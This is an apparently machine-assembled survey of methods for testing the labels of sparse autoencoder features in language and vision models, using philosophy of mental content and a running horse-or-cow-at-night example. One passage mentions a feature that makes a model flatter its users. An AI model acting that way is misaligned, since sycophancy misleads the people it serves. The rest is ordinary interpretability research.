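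Tian and colleagues collect 15 activating snippets per feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating one. A language model reads these snippets, without any label, and writes ten new texts like them. If seven of the ten activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.7. In early trials, they also showed the model an automatic label, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think some of the labels were too general.

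Most features in Tian and colleagues' main experiment scored well on sensitivity, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The experiment covered only 2,061 of the 10,000 SAE features they had sampled, because they excluded features that were too rare or that stopped firing when they shortened the texts. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features.

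People rated texts without knowing where they came from, to check whether some generated texts had failed to activate a feature because they were too different from its real examples. The raters judged 79% of these failed texts to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

A feature can be inactive on texts that look to people just like the ones that activate it. It may depend on something people overlook in a short snippet, in which case a label based on what people see will be too broad. Or it may represent what people think it does but sometimes fail to activate when that is present, an error that is impossible on the purely correlational view.

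Combining this test with one based on the label helps locate a fault. If texts like the examples activate the feature but texts written from the label don't, the label is probably wrong. If neither kind of text activates it reliably, a better label may be hard to find, because readers can't see what sets the examples apart.

Puri and colleagues found that texts written from labels activate the features of larger SAEs less often than those of smaller ones, which they attributed to slightly inaccurate labels. Tian and colleagues used no labels and still found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, across seven types of SAE, so inaccurate labels can't be the whole explanation.

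A related test changes the wording of a text but keeps its meaning. Suppose a feature is labeled "apologies" and every example contains the English word "sorry". If the feature also fires on a German apology and on "please forgive me", "apologies" is a better label than "the word 'sorry'". If it fires on "a sorry state of affairs", where the word has a different meaning, but not on the German apology, "the word 'sorry'" is the better label.

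Generated texts can also make labels too narrow. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. An explainer wrote labels from these texts, and a scorer applied the labels to natural text. With these labels, the scorer recognised 38% of the texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% with labels from natural examples, but it was better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the narrow labels to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since the training rewarded strong activation and not variety.

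Their model also failed to activate about 11% of the features in eight attempts. Features related to lists and tables were much harder for it to activate than features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a feature's direction sometimes doesn't contain enough information about the context in which the feature fires. If so, a test that relies on such a generator will miss the contexts that matter for those features.

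### Counterfactual images

Ideally, two contrasting images would differ in only one respect. Such pairs are difficult to find among photographs, because two pictures that differ in whether someone wears glasses will usually differ in many other ways. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, therefore tried generating the pairs. They took the vision model's internal representation of an image, shifted it towards high and then towards low activity of the feature, and used an image generator to turn each result into a picture. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in the concept that the feature represents.

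They gave such pairs to an explainer and compared the resulting labels with labels from other kinds of contrast. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in percent. The explainer was GPT-4.1 except in the second column.

| Inactive images shown to the explainer | Faces | Faces (Qwen3) | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
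| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (closer match of two methods) | 59.7 | 59.0 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

For faces, the generated pairs gave GPT-4.1 a small advantage over random images, but Qwen3 did better with random images. For tissue slides and satellite images, the pairs gave worse labels than showing no inactive images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the type of concept. Someone can remove a hat from a portrait without changing the face, but removing "open water" from a satellite image may mean replacing the entire picture, and it isn't clear what should replace the water.

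Similar real images did worse than random ones in every column. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images rarely differ in only the relevant respect. Precision fell along with recall, so the explainer seems to have picked up irrelevant differences between the images. The fall in precision also suggests that the scores were not lower merely because the test images, half active and half inactive, failed to reward more precise labels.

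The finding by Meissen and colleagues doesn't contradict the case for testing labels on near misses. They varied the inputs given to the explainer for writing a label, whereas Ma and colleagues also use similar sentences to test labels. A misleading comparison can lead the explainer to write a wrong label, but in testing, an image that fits the label without activating the feature is evidence against the label, whatever else the image contains.

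The study of tissue slides also contains a case like the cow at night. According to Meissen and colleagues, a feature for hypochromasia, or unusually pale staining, may respond most strongly to slides with no tissue on them. They consider these slides outliers that are unrepresentative of the concept, and recommend choosing examples that activate the feature more moderately. That may well produce a more useful label, but the reason for excluding the empty slides comes from knowing what a pathologist would want the feature to detect. It can't come from the activations, because the empty slides activate the feature most strongly.

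### Labels that many features share

A label that correctly describes one feature may describe many others equally well. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and measured it in labels that people had written for an earlier study of features in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features in 18 layers.

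McCann also calculated how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking one of $N$ features at random involves $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, then learning the label leaves $\log_2 n_a$ bits, so the average information it provides is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of the 722 features takes $\log_2 N = 9.50$ bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The 235 labels would have provided only 7.88 bits even if they had been used equally often.

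Each label applies to about three features on average, which understates the overlap because a feature picked at random is more likely to come from a large group. The sizes of the fifteen largest groups imply that the average feature belongs to a group of more than 20 features that share a label.

McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia and mentions removing one duplicate, which would leave a sample of 746 features, not 722. This discrepancy is too small to change the overall result. Even if all 24 missing features had unique labels, 79.5% of features would still share a label with another feature.

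The choice of features is a more serious limitation. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she". Features related to one small area of grammar are bound to have similar labels, so the percentage can't be applied to a whole SAE. McCann partly explains Gemma's higher collision rate in the same way.

McCann expects collision to be at least as common in automatic labels but didn't measure it. Length is one reason to doubt this, since the human labels averaged three words, while the explainer in EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline produced about 30 tokens per feature. Long labels will seldom be identical, even if they mean the same thing, and McCann counts only exact matches. In his data, "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) are different labels. Comparing the meanings of automatic labels, as *SAEExplainer* did, would be more informative.

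### Whether a shared label is a fault

McCann's measure scores a label higher the more precisely it identifies a feature. But a label is supposed to give a feature's content, and two features can have the same content. If a network has one feature for plural nouns in layer 3 and another in layer 9, "plural nouns" may be the right label for both. A label like "unit 4,102 in layer 9" would provide all 9.50 bits without describing what the unit represents.

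McCann accepts that some collisions may be harmless, for example if a model represents the same concept in several layers as part of one process. The notes that accompany the labels suggest that other collisions are not harmless. Some features labelled "plural nouns" fire in algebra, some in scientific contexts and some in several languages, and some predict words such as "are" and "were". These differences might well belong in the label. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes containing hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

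When two features share a label, researchers can look for texts that activate one feature and not the other, and check whether those texts have something in common. If one feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, for example, the shared label is too broad for it. There is no reason to give different labels to two features that fire on the same texts and have the same effects.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that depends on such texts. For a feature $f$, the evaluator chooses a set $D(f)$ of $k$ features that fire on many of the same texts. For each feature $g$ in the set, the evaluator takes a text $t^+$ on which $f$ fires and $g$ doesn't, and a text $t^-$ on which $g$ fires and $f$ doesn't. The scorer reads the label $E(f)$ and estimates the probability $J$ that each text activates $f$. The score is the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher probability:

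$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big]$$

Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in biology. The label "plural nouns" gives the scorer no basis for choosing between "the roots of the equation" and "the roots of the plant", but the label "plural nouns in algebra" fits only the first. McCann expects "plural nouns" to score about 0.5, but that requires the scorer's estimates to differ slightly by chance. If the scorer gives both texts the same probability, the formula counts the pair as a failure, and the label could score 0. Counting a tie as half a success would fix this.

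McCann hasn't yet run the test. He estimates that with eight similar features and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

He also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which takes less computation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to about 0.009. This correction penalizes a correct label as much as an incomplete one, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural". The discrimination score is more useful because it depends on whether the features behave differently.

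McCann argues that ordinary detection can't reveal collisions, and proves that two features with the same label and the same activity on the test texts must get the same score. The proof is correct, but it covers only features that the test texts don't distinguish. The discrimination score can't distinguish such features either, because no test text activates one but not the other. If their activity differs, ordinary detection can catch the fault as long as the texts on which the feature is silent include plural nouns from biology. McCann's method has the advantage that it shows where to look for them.

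### Splitting and absorption

Some features have misleading labels because of how SAEs divide up the model's activations. In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller SAE has one broad feature. A "plural nouns" feature might become separate features for plural nouns in algebra, biology and news reports. An explainer that labels all of them "plural nouns" leaves out what distinguishes them. Splitting could account for some collisions within a layer, such as the ten features labelled "she" in one part of one layer, but not for collisions between layers, because each SAE is trained on a single part of the model.

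Feature absorption produces a label that omits an exception. Tian and colleagues give the example of a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Because training rewards sparsity, the mathematics feature may stop firing on algebra, where the algebra feature fires instead.

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Let $m$ and $a$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose that the model's activation is $m$ on most mathematical texts and $m + a$ on algebra. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, both fire on algebra with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. The SAE could instead give the algebra feature the direction

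$$d = \frac{m + a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This feature alone can reproduce $m + a$ with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty on total activity is lower, so training favours the version in which the mathematics feature does not activate on algebra.

An explainer then receives texts about geometry, calculus and statistics, and writes the label "mathematics". Nothing in those texts shows that the feature fails to fire on algebra. Algebra texts would reveal this as near misses, but the evaluator has to find them. McCann's method might not help here, because it looks for features that fire on the same texts, and absorption prevents the two features from firing together. Comparing directions works better, since the cosine similarity between $m$ and $d$ is 0.71 in the example, and a search for features with similar directions should therefore find the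 algebra feature.

After finding the exception, a researcher might change the label to "mathematics other than algebra", which would accurately describe when the SAE feature fires. But the model's activation on algebra still contains $m$ in full, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't represent algebra as mathematics. A researcher can check this by measuring the model's activation along $m$ directly. The result is 1 for both algebra and other mathematics, so the exception comes from the SAE and not from the model.

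### Why the horse or cow at night passes every test

Each of these contrasts favours the label that best matches the feature's activity. This improves an over-broad label, but it gives the wrong label for the horse feature if cows at night activate the feature by mistake.

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Does "horse" fit? | Does "horse or cow at night" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
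| Horse at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cow by day | No | No | No |
| Donkey at night | No | No | No |
| Cow at night | Yes | No | Yes |

Near misses such as the donkey and the cow by day don't count against the disjunctive label, because it already excludes them. Counterfactual pairs don't count against it either. If someone brightens the picture of the cow at night until the feature stops firing, the disjunctive label predicts the change and "horse" doesn't.

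Contrasting features gives the same result. Suppose the network also has a cow feature that fires only by day. McCann's test could pair a cow at night, which activates the horse feature, with a cow by day, which activates the cow feature. The label "horse or cow at night" gets a higher discrimination score than "horse" because it identifies the picture that activates the horse feature, while "horse" fits neither picture.

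Testing contrasting inputs can sometimes remove an "or" from a label by showing what the cases have in common. If the feature also fires on a moose at night and on a horse-shaped statue, "large four-legged outline" may be a better label than a list of animals. But under this label, as under "looks like a horse", the activation on the cow at night is correct, and the inputs alone give no reason to call it a mistake.

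Testers can also try only the contrasts they think of, and changing one thing at a time can mislead them when a feature responds to either of two things. Suppose a feature fires on any page that has a list of ingredients or the line "Serves 4", and every recipe in the test has both. If a tester removes just one, the feature still fires because the other remains, so the tester might conclude that neither matters. The tester would have to remove both from the same recipe to find out that they do.

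The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of properties that someone could remove from the activating texts. With 20 properties, there are 20 ways to remove one, 190 ways to remove two and more than a million ways to remove some combination. A language model that writes the counterexamples can test more of these combinations than a person can, but it may miss the same alternatives as the explainer. For example, if no counterexample puts "Serves 4" at the top of a car manual, the label "recipes" can pass every test even though the feature fires on that line wherever it appears.

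## Evidence from interventions on the feature

Changing the input shows when the horse feature fires, but not whether its firing on cows at night is a mistake or part of what it represents. Later layers use the feature's activity to predict the next words, and any difference would appear in whether they use it as a sign of a horse or of either animal. In consumer-based theories such as Millikan's, content depends on this later use. A researcher can study it by keeping the text the same and changing the feature's activity.

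### A cow at night, with the feature on and off

Suppose a language model reads a passage about a cow that has wandered out of the milking shed at night. A woman feels her way towards it in the dark, and the passage ends at "she put her hand on its". The horse feature is active. A researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with the feature set to zero. The table gives invented probabilities for the next word, with two possible results for the normal run.

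| Next word | Feature off | Feature on, first result | Feature on, second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mane" | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| "udder" | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| Anything else | 80% | 48% | 40% |

The passage continues with "udder". The model's loss on that word is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave it. With the feature off, the loss is 2.30. In the first result, the feature raises the loss to 3.91 because it makes the model expect a horse. This supports the label "horse", under which the activation is an error. In the second result, the feature lowers the loss to 1.20 by making words related to either animal more likely. This supports the label "horse or cow at night", under which the activation is correct. Two features could fire on the same texts and still differ in this way.

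Testing the feature on only one passage can be misleading. The feature might raise the probability of "mane" in passages about horses and "udder" in passages about cows, because later layers combine it with other clues, such as the milking shed. It would then indicate a large farm animal, and other features would determine which animal. To rule this out, the researcher would have to repeat the test on horses by day, horses at night and cows at night.

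The passage must also present the animal as a cow. If the narrator mistakes a cow for a horse, the next word may well be "mane", and the horse feature then improves the prediction. Because a language model predicts text, a feature that activates on the narrator's mistake may be working correctly.

### Error as a bad prediction

The idea behind this test appears in the comment under *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* in which an observer sees a dim shape and predicts the colour of its fur. The commenter considers a concept an arbitrary label that can't itself be right or wrong, though predictions based on it can be. On this view, a horse neuron's response to a cow is mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions.

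The commenter preferred this account to one based on function because people can be wrong about things that don't affect their evolutionary fitness, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. A teleosemantic theorist could reply that the ability to tell objects apart has a function even if telling stars from comets never helped anyone. The prediction test is still more practical, because a researcher can apply it without knowing how the neuron came to exist.

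An observer's overall prediction doesn't show what one neuron contributes. If the observer gives even odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the cause might be one neuron that means "horse or cow at night", or a horse neuron and a cow neuron that are both weakly active. Switching off one neuron at a time would distinguish these cases.

A feature's effect on one prediction is also an unreliable sign of whether it represents the passage correctly. A passage about a real horse might continue with "its bandaged leg", and the horse feature could make "bandaged" less likely even though it was right about the horse. In the cow passage, the horse feature could by luck make the right next word more likely, if that word is "tail". A researcher therefore has to average over many passages and check that the feature changes the probabilities of the relevant words.

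### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns a similar idea into a set of tests. She proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

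She offers these as building blocks that different theories of representation can develop in their own ways. The tests apply to whole activation vectors, but a researcher could adapt them to a single feature.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activations $h$ is

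$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. So if a probe has a low loss on unseen inputs, the activations must carry information about the property.

To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher reduces it by changing the activations so that every plausible probe predicts the property with less confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. If the model then performs worse in the expected way, it was using the information. A referee gave Harding an example of what "expected" means. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the change makes these equally likely, the model was using information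 about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its answer may be worse, but the change has affected the tense and not the number.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activations. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing other properties. If the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

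The same test would work on the passage about a cow at night. If a probe for the kind of animal outputs "horse", the researcher can shift the activations until the probe outputs "cow" and check whether "udder" becomes more likely. But the researcher first has to choose which property to probe for. If the property is "horse or cow at night", the correct answer for this passage is yes, and the probe presumably gives that answer, so there is no error to correct.

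The first result in the table supports the label "horse" over the disjunctive label, because the model gives "mane" 25 times the probability of "udder". A defender of the disjunctive label could say that the shift to "cow" helps because it adds information: the activations correctly represented one of two animals, and the researcher specified which. But missing information alone wouldn't explain why "mane" is so much more probable than "udder" in the first result.

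Harding accepts that her criteria do little to settle which of several possible contents a state has. If researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, she thinks it may really be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

### How erasing one property can damage others

These tests require an intervention that changes one property and leaves the others alone. Iterative null space projection, a common method for erasing information, trains a linear probe to predict a property and then removes the part of the activations that lies along the directions the probe uses. It repeats this with a new probe on what is left until linear probes can no longer predict the property.

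Harding objects that this removes both too little and too much. It removes too little because a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards, and later layers of the model might do the same. It removes too much because other properties may depend on overlapping directions. Suppose one probe detects horses from a direction $u$ and another detects darkness from a direction $v$, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. An activation equal to $v$ gives a darkness reading of 1. After the erasure of $u$, the reading is

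$$(v - 0.6u)\cdot v = 1 - 0.36 = 0.64$$

The model has lost over a third of its signal for darkness. If its predictions about the cow then get worse, the researcher can't tell whether the model was using information about the animal or about the night. Harding points out that some overlap is unavoidable once there are more properties than dimensions. The method also makes the probe as uncertain as possible, although testing whether the model uses the information only requires making the probe less certain.

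One check is to remove an equally large random set of directions and see whether this does as much damage. Harding also suggests adjusting the activations in small steps while penalizing any change in the predictions of the probes for other properties. Another method replaces the activations with those from a different text, such as a passage about a cow by day. This doesn't require finding a direction, but it assumes that the model represents the second cow correctly and that the two passages differ in no other relevant way.

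The same objection applies to setting an SAE feature to zero. Doing so subtracts the feature's direction, scaled by its activity, which may also remove some of the signal of features with similar directions.

### Information and use together

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two kinds of principle in most theories of mental content. Information principles depend on a state's causes, and use principles depend on its effects. He regards Harding's third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, as a requirement for any theory of content, not as something that determines which content a state has.

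Chalmers thinks that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use often don't determine which of several contents is correct. Many theorists therefore combine the two, as interpretability researchers sometimes do. In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Their probes could read from its activations whether there was a black tile on a particular square. When they changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The probe shows that the activations carry information about the tile, and the changed moves show that the network uses it.

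In his discussion of SAEs, Chalmers includes a real case that resembles the horse and the cow. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the feature. The inputs suggest the label "the Golden Gate Bridge, or sometimes another bridge", while the effect of amplification suggests "the Golden Gate Bridge".

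That doesn't show that the other activations are errors, because a weak response to another bridge might accurately represent its resemblance to the Golden Gate. A more direct test would be to set the feature to zero on a text about the Brooklyn Bridge that activates it. If the model had been assigning too much probability to words about San Francisco, and the intervention removes the excess, the activation was probably a mistake.

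### Labels from effects

Researchers have known since the first automated labels that a description of a feature's activations can miss its effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the point to Bills and colleagues (2023). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites another 2023 paper, *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons* by Huang and colleagues, to support the view that a faithful interpretation shouldn't rely on one opaque language model to explain another.

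One response is to keep the usual labels but score them by how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues proposed such an intervention score, and Puri and colleagues' faithfulness measure has a similar purpose. In the horse example, a scorer could compare texts the model writes with and without the feature raised. The label "horse" would score well if raising the feature led to stories about saddles and stables. "Horse or cow at night" would score worse if no cows appeared. Liu and Deng object that researchers have so far used intervention scores only to refine labels that come from correlations.

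Another response is to write the label from the effects in the first place. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues compute which words a feature's direction makes more likely and use them to improve the labels. Liu and Deng go further and do without an explainer and activating texts. They treat a feature as having two directions. The encoder's direction determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder's direction is what it adds to the model's activations when it fires. For feature $i$, they compute two lists of scores, with one score for each token in the vocabulary:

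$$\ell_E^i = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)}\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_U^i = \mathrm{FinalNorm}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}\big)\,W_U$$

The matrix $W_E$ contains the model's vectors for input tokens, and $W_U$ turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. FinalNorm rescales those activations just before this step. The first list shows which tokens should switch the feature on, and the second shows which tokens the feature should make more likely. For one feature in the model Gemma-2-9B, the second list begins with words such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

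Most features have no such tidy list. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation of them, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models are semantic on the output side. The share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting features, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied the cutoffs.

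Ablation experiments tested the predicted effects of 100 semantic features in each layer examined. Each experiment set a feature to zero in the text that activated it most strongly, then measured the change in the score of the token it was predicted to promote most. A comparison experiment did the same with a non-semantic feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the non-semantic ones.

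These results show that the decoder's direction can predict what a feature does, but they don't show what the feature does when it fires by mistake, because they come from the strongest activating text, where mistakes are least likely. To test this for the horse feature, researchers would have to apply the same ablation to its weaker activations and to texts about other animals.

Some features may also have no promoted words to examine. Liu and Deng found features whose direction affects which earlier words the next layer's attention draws on. Removing one of these features changed the relevant attention far more than removing a comparison feature did. A horse feature of this type might make a later layer attend to the word "shed" without itself making "mane" or "udder" more likely. The researcher would need to follow the effect through further layers before drawing a conclusion about the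 feature's content.

### Whether a feature has one effect

A label based on effects is easiest to write if the feature does the same thing every time. Hoang and colleagues tested this on three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They removed a feature from up to 64 texts on which it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. For each text $c$, the effect of removing feature $j$ is

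$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\big(\hat{h}_{j\downarrow}^{(c)}\big) - \phi^{(c)}\big(\bar{h}^{(c)}\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, $\hat{h}_{j\downarrow}^{(c)}$ is the same reconstruction without feature $j$, and $\phi^{(c)}$ is the rest of the model, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Comparing two reconstructions avoids mistaking the SAE's inaccuracy for an effect of the feature. Hoang and colleagues then asked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across texts.

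One group of features helped the model supply facts about a city's country. The table covers the features in this group that had at least eight usable texts.

| Effects across texts | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite directions along one line | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several distinct directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Combinations of a few directions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
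| Diffuse or no supported pattern | 6,620 | 718 | 1,211 |
| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features had one consistent effect. Consistent effects were also rare among features that were active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 of these features across four tasks and the three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. The effects had a consistent direction for 3 of them, combined a few directions for another 3, and were diffuse or fitted no pattern for the rest.

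The features still mattered on one task, where removing nine of them together reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a copying feature does the same job each time but promotes whatever word the model has to copy, which might be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A label based on the promoted words would be "apple, car or something else", but "copies the word that came next last time" would describe the feature much better.

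A consistent direction wouldn't settle the horse case either, because the feature has one direction whether it promotes "mane" in every passage or promotes "mane" and "udder" together in every passage. If it promotes "mane" in some passages and "udder" in others, it has two directions, but Hoang and colleagues warn against calling it polysemantic for that reason, since several directions may reflect only the wording of the prompts or the position of the tokens. Their results also come from one layer of one small model, and most of the features they selected either had too few usable texts or showed no pattern that they could name with their method.

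### Why strong steering can hide a disjunction

Raising a feature's activity usually has a clearer effect than removing the feature, but it can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Harding warns that an intervention may move activations so far from their usual values that the model behaves strangely, and that the problem can grow with each later layer.

For the disjunction problem, strong steering has a more specific fault. Suppose each unit of a feature's activity raises the score of "mane" by 0.5 and the score of "udder" by 0.45, and that the two words would otherwise be equally likely. The ratio of their probabilities at activity $a$ is then

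$$\frac{P(\text{mane})}{P(\text{udder})} = e^{(0.5 - 0.45)\,a}$$

At an ordinary activity of 4, "mane" is only 1.2 times as likely as "udder", which supports the disjunctive label. If the researcher raises the activity to 100 and the scores keep rising in proportion, "mane" becomes about 148 times as likely as "udder". The model would write about horses and hardly ever about cows, and the researcher would conclude that the feature means "horse".

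The effects of steering also depend on the text. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering worked on some prompts and had the opposite of the intended effect on others. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues' sanity checks, in which SAEs with parts frozen at random values edited a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a unit that the model uses.

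Ablation avoids extreme values, but it can miss a feature's effect. Other parts of the network may compensate for the missing feature, leaving the output unchanged even though the model normally uses that feature. Harding suggests reading the model's provisional prediction after each later layer, which could show an effect before the compensation removes it. Ablation may also create a state that never occurs in ordinary text. Zero is a normal value for a single feature, but the horse feature may never be zero when every other sign of a horse is present.

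### When inputs and outputs suggest different labels

Liu and Deng found that a feature's input and output sides often can't both provide a label. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers respond to a coherent set of input tokens, but hardly any promote a coherent set of output tokens. The pattern reverses in the last layer, where over half promote a coherent set. In the Gemma models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, input and output coherence change similarly across the layers. Arad and colleagues (2025), whom Hoang and colleagues cite, likewise distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes.

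The two labels can differ without any error. A feature might fire on "once upon a" and promote "time". An explainer would label it as the opening of a fairy tale from its inputs, and as the word "time" from its outputs. This difference isn't an error, because the feature's function is to predict one from the other. The cow at night is different because "mane" is a bad prediction there.

Where the labels conflict, Neander's theory of content gives priority to the inputs, and Millikan's to the outputs. Harding designed her tests to suit both kinds of theory, so the tests can't decide between them. A practical solution is to record both labels, as in "fires on horses and some cows at night; makes horse words more likely", without deciding which one gives the content.

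The effects of an intervention can also suggest a content that the feature doesn't have. Templeton and colleagues found a feature they labelled sycophancy. Chalmers points out that a system, like a person, can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. A feature that makes a model flatter its users might represent something else, such as the user's wish for approval, or it might change the model's behaviour without representing anything.

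### The disjunction problem on the output side

A label based on a feature's effects is still a generalisation from a list. If a feature promotes "mane", "saddle" and "stable", an explainer has to guess what these words have in common, and it can choose a label that is too broad, such as "animals". An evaluator could show that this label is too broad by comparing texts the model writes when the horse feature is raised with texts it writes when a cow or dog feature is raised.

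The list may also contain side effects. "Stable" can mean a building for horses or "steady", so if the horse feature makes the word more likely, it may do so even in a sentence about the economy. An explainer that has to account for every effect might write "horses, or things that don't change". The second half would be an error disjunct, but the error would be in what the feature does rather than in when it fires.

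Fodor's argument therefore also applies to effects. Just as a state can never fire by mistake if it represents whatever best fits its causes, the rest of the network can never respond to it wrongly if it represents whatever best fits its effects. Suppose the feature fires on a cow at night and makes the model predict a saddle. The feature may represent a horse and have fired wrongly, or it may represent a large animal in the dark and have fired correctly, in which case the later layers wrongly predicted a saddle. Both explanations fit the first result in the table.

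A researcher could try to choose between the labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night" by checking on which passages the feature lowers the model's loss. Suppose the feature fires on 90 passages about horses and 10 about cows at night. Removing it raises the loss by 0.4 on each horse passage and lowers it by 1.6 on each cow passage. The feature therefore reduces the total loss by $90 \times 0.4 - 10 \times 1.6 = 20$, and all of the benefit comes from the horse passages. An explainer given only the passages on which the feature helped would probably write "horse". The same procedure would keep both halves of the label "tide tables or wedding vows" for a feature that helps on both kinds of passage.

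This is close to Shea's rule that content is whatever explains a system's success, and it gives a reason to exclude cows from the label that neither the feature's causes nor its effects provide alone. But someone has to sort the passages into kinds before averaging. The feature might help on a single cow passage that continues with "tail", and an explainer given that passage would have to include cows again. The procedure also can't separate horses from anything that accompanies them in every passage of the sample.

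## Evidence from training history

A feature that activates on horses, and also on cows at night, can worsen a model's predictions about those cows and still lower its total loss, because it improves predictions about horses by more. This net benefit during training may explain why the network has the feature. If training counts as a kind of selection, the feature's function is to indicate horses, and its activity on cows is an error.

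### Whether gradient descent gives features functions

Language models learn by gradient descent. The model predicts the next token of a text, the loss $L$ measures how bad the prediction was, and each weight $\theta_j$ changes by

$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so the final weights are largely there because of what they did for the predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this a form of artificial selection. On their view, a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats training as selection through learning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*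 (2025) discusses a more general version, on which the standard of success comes from whatever stabilised a system's dispositions in the past.

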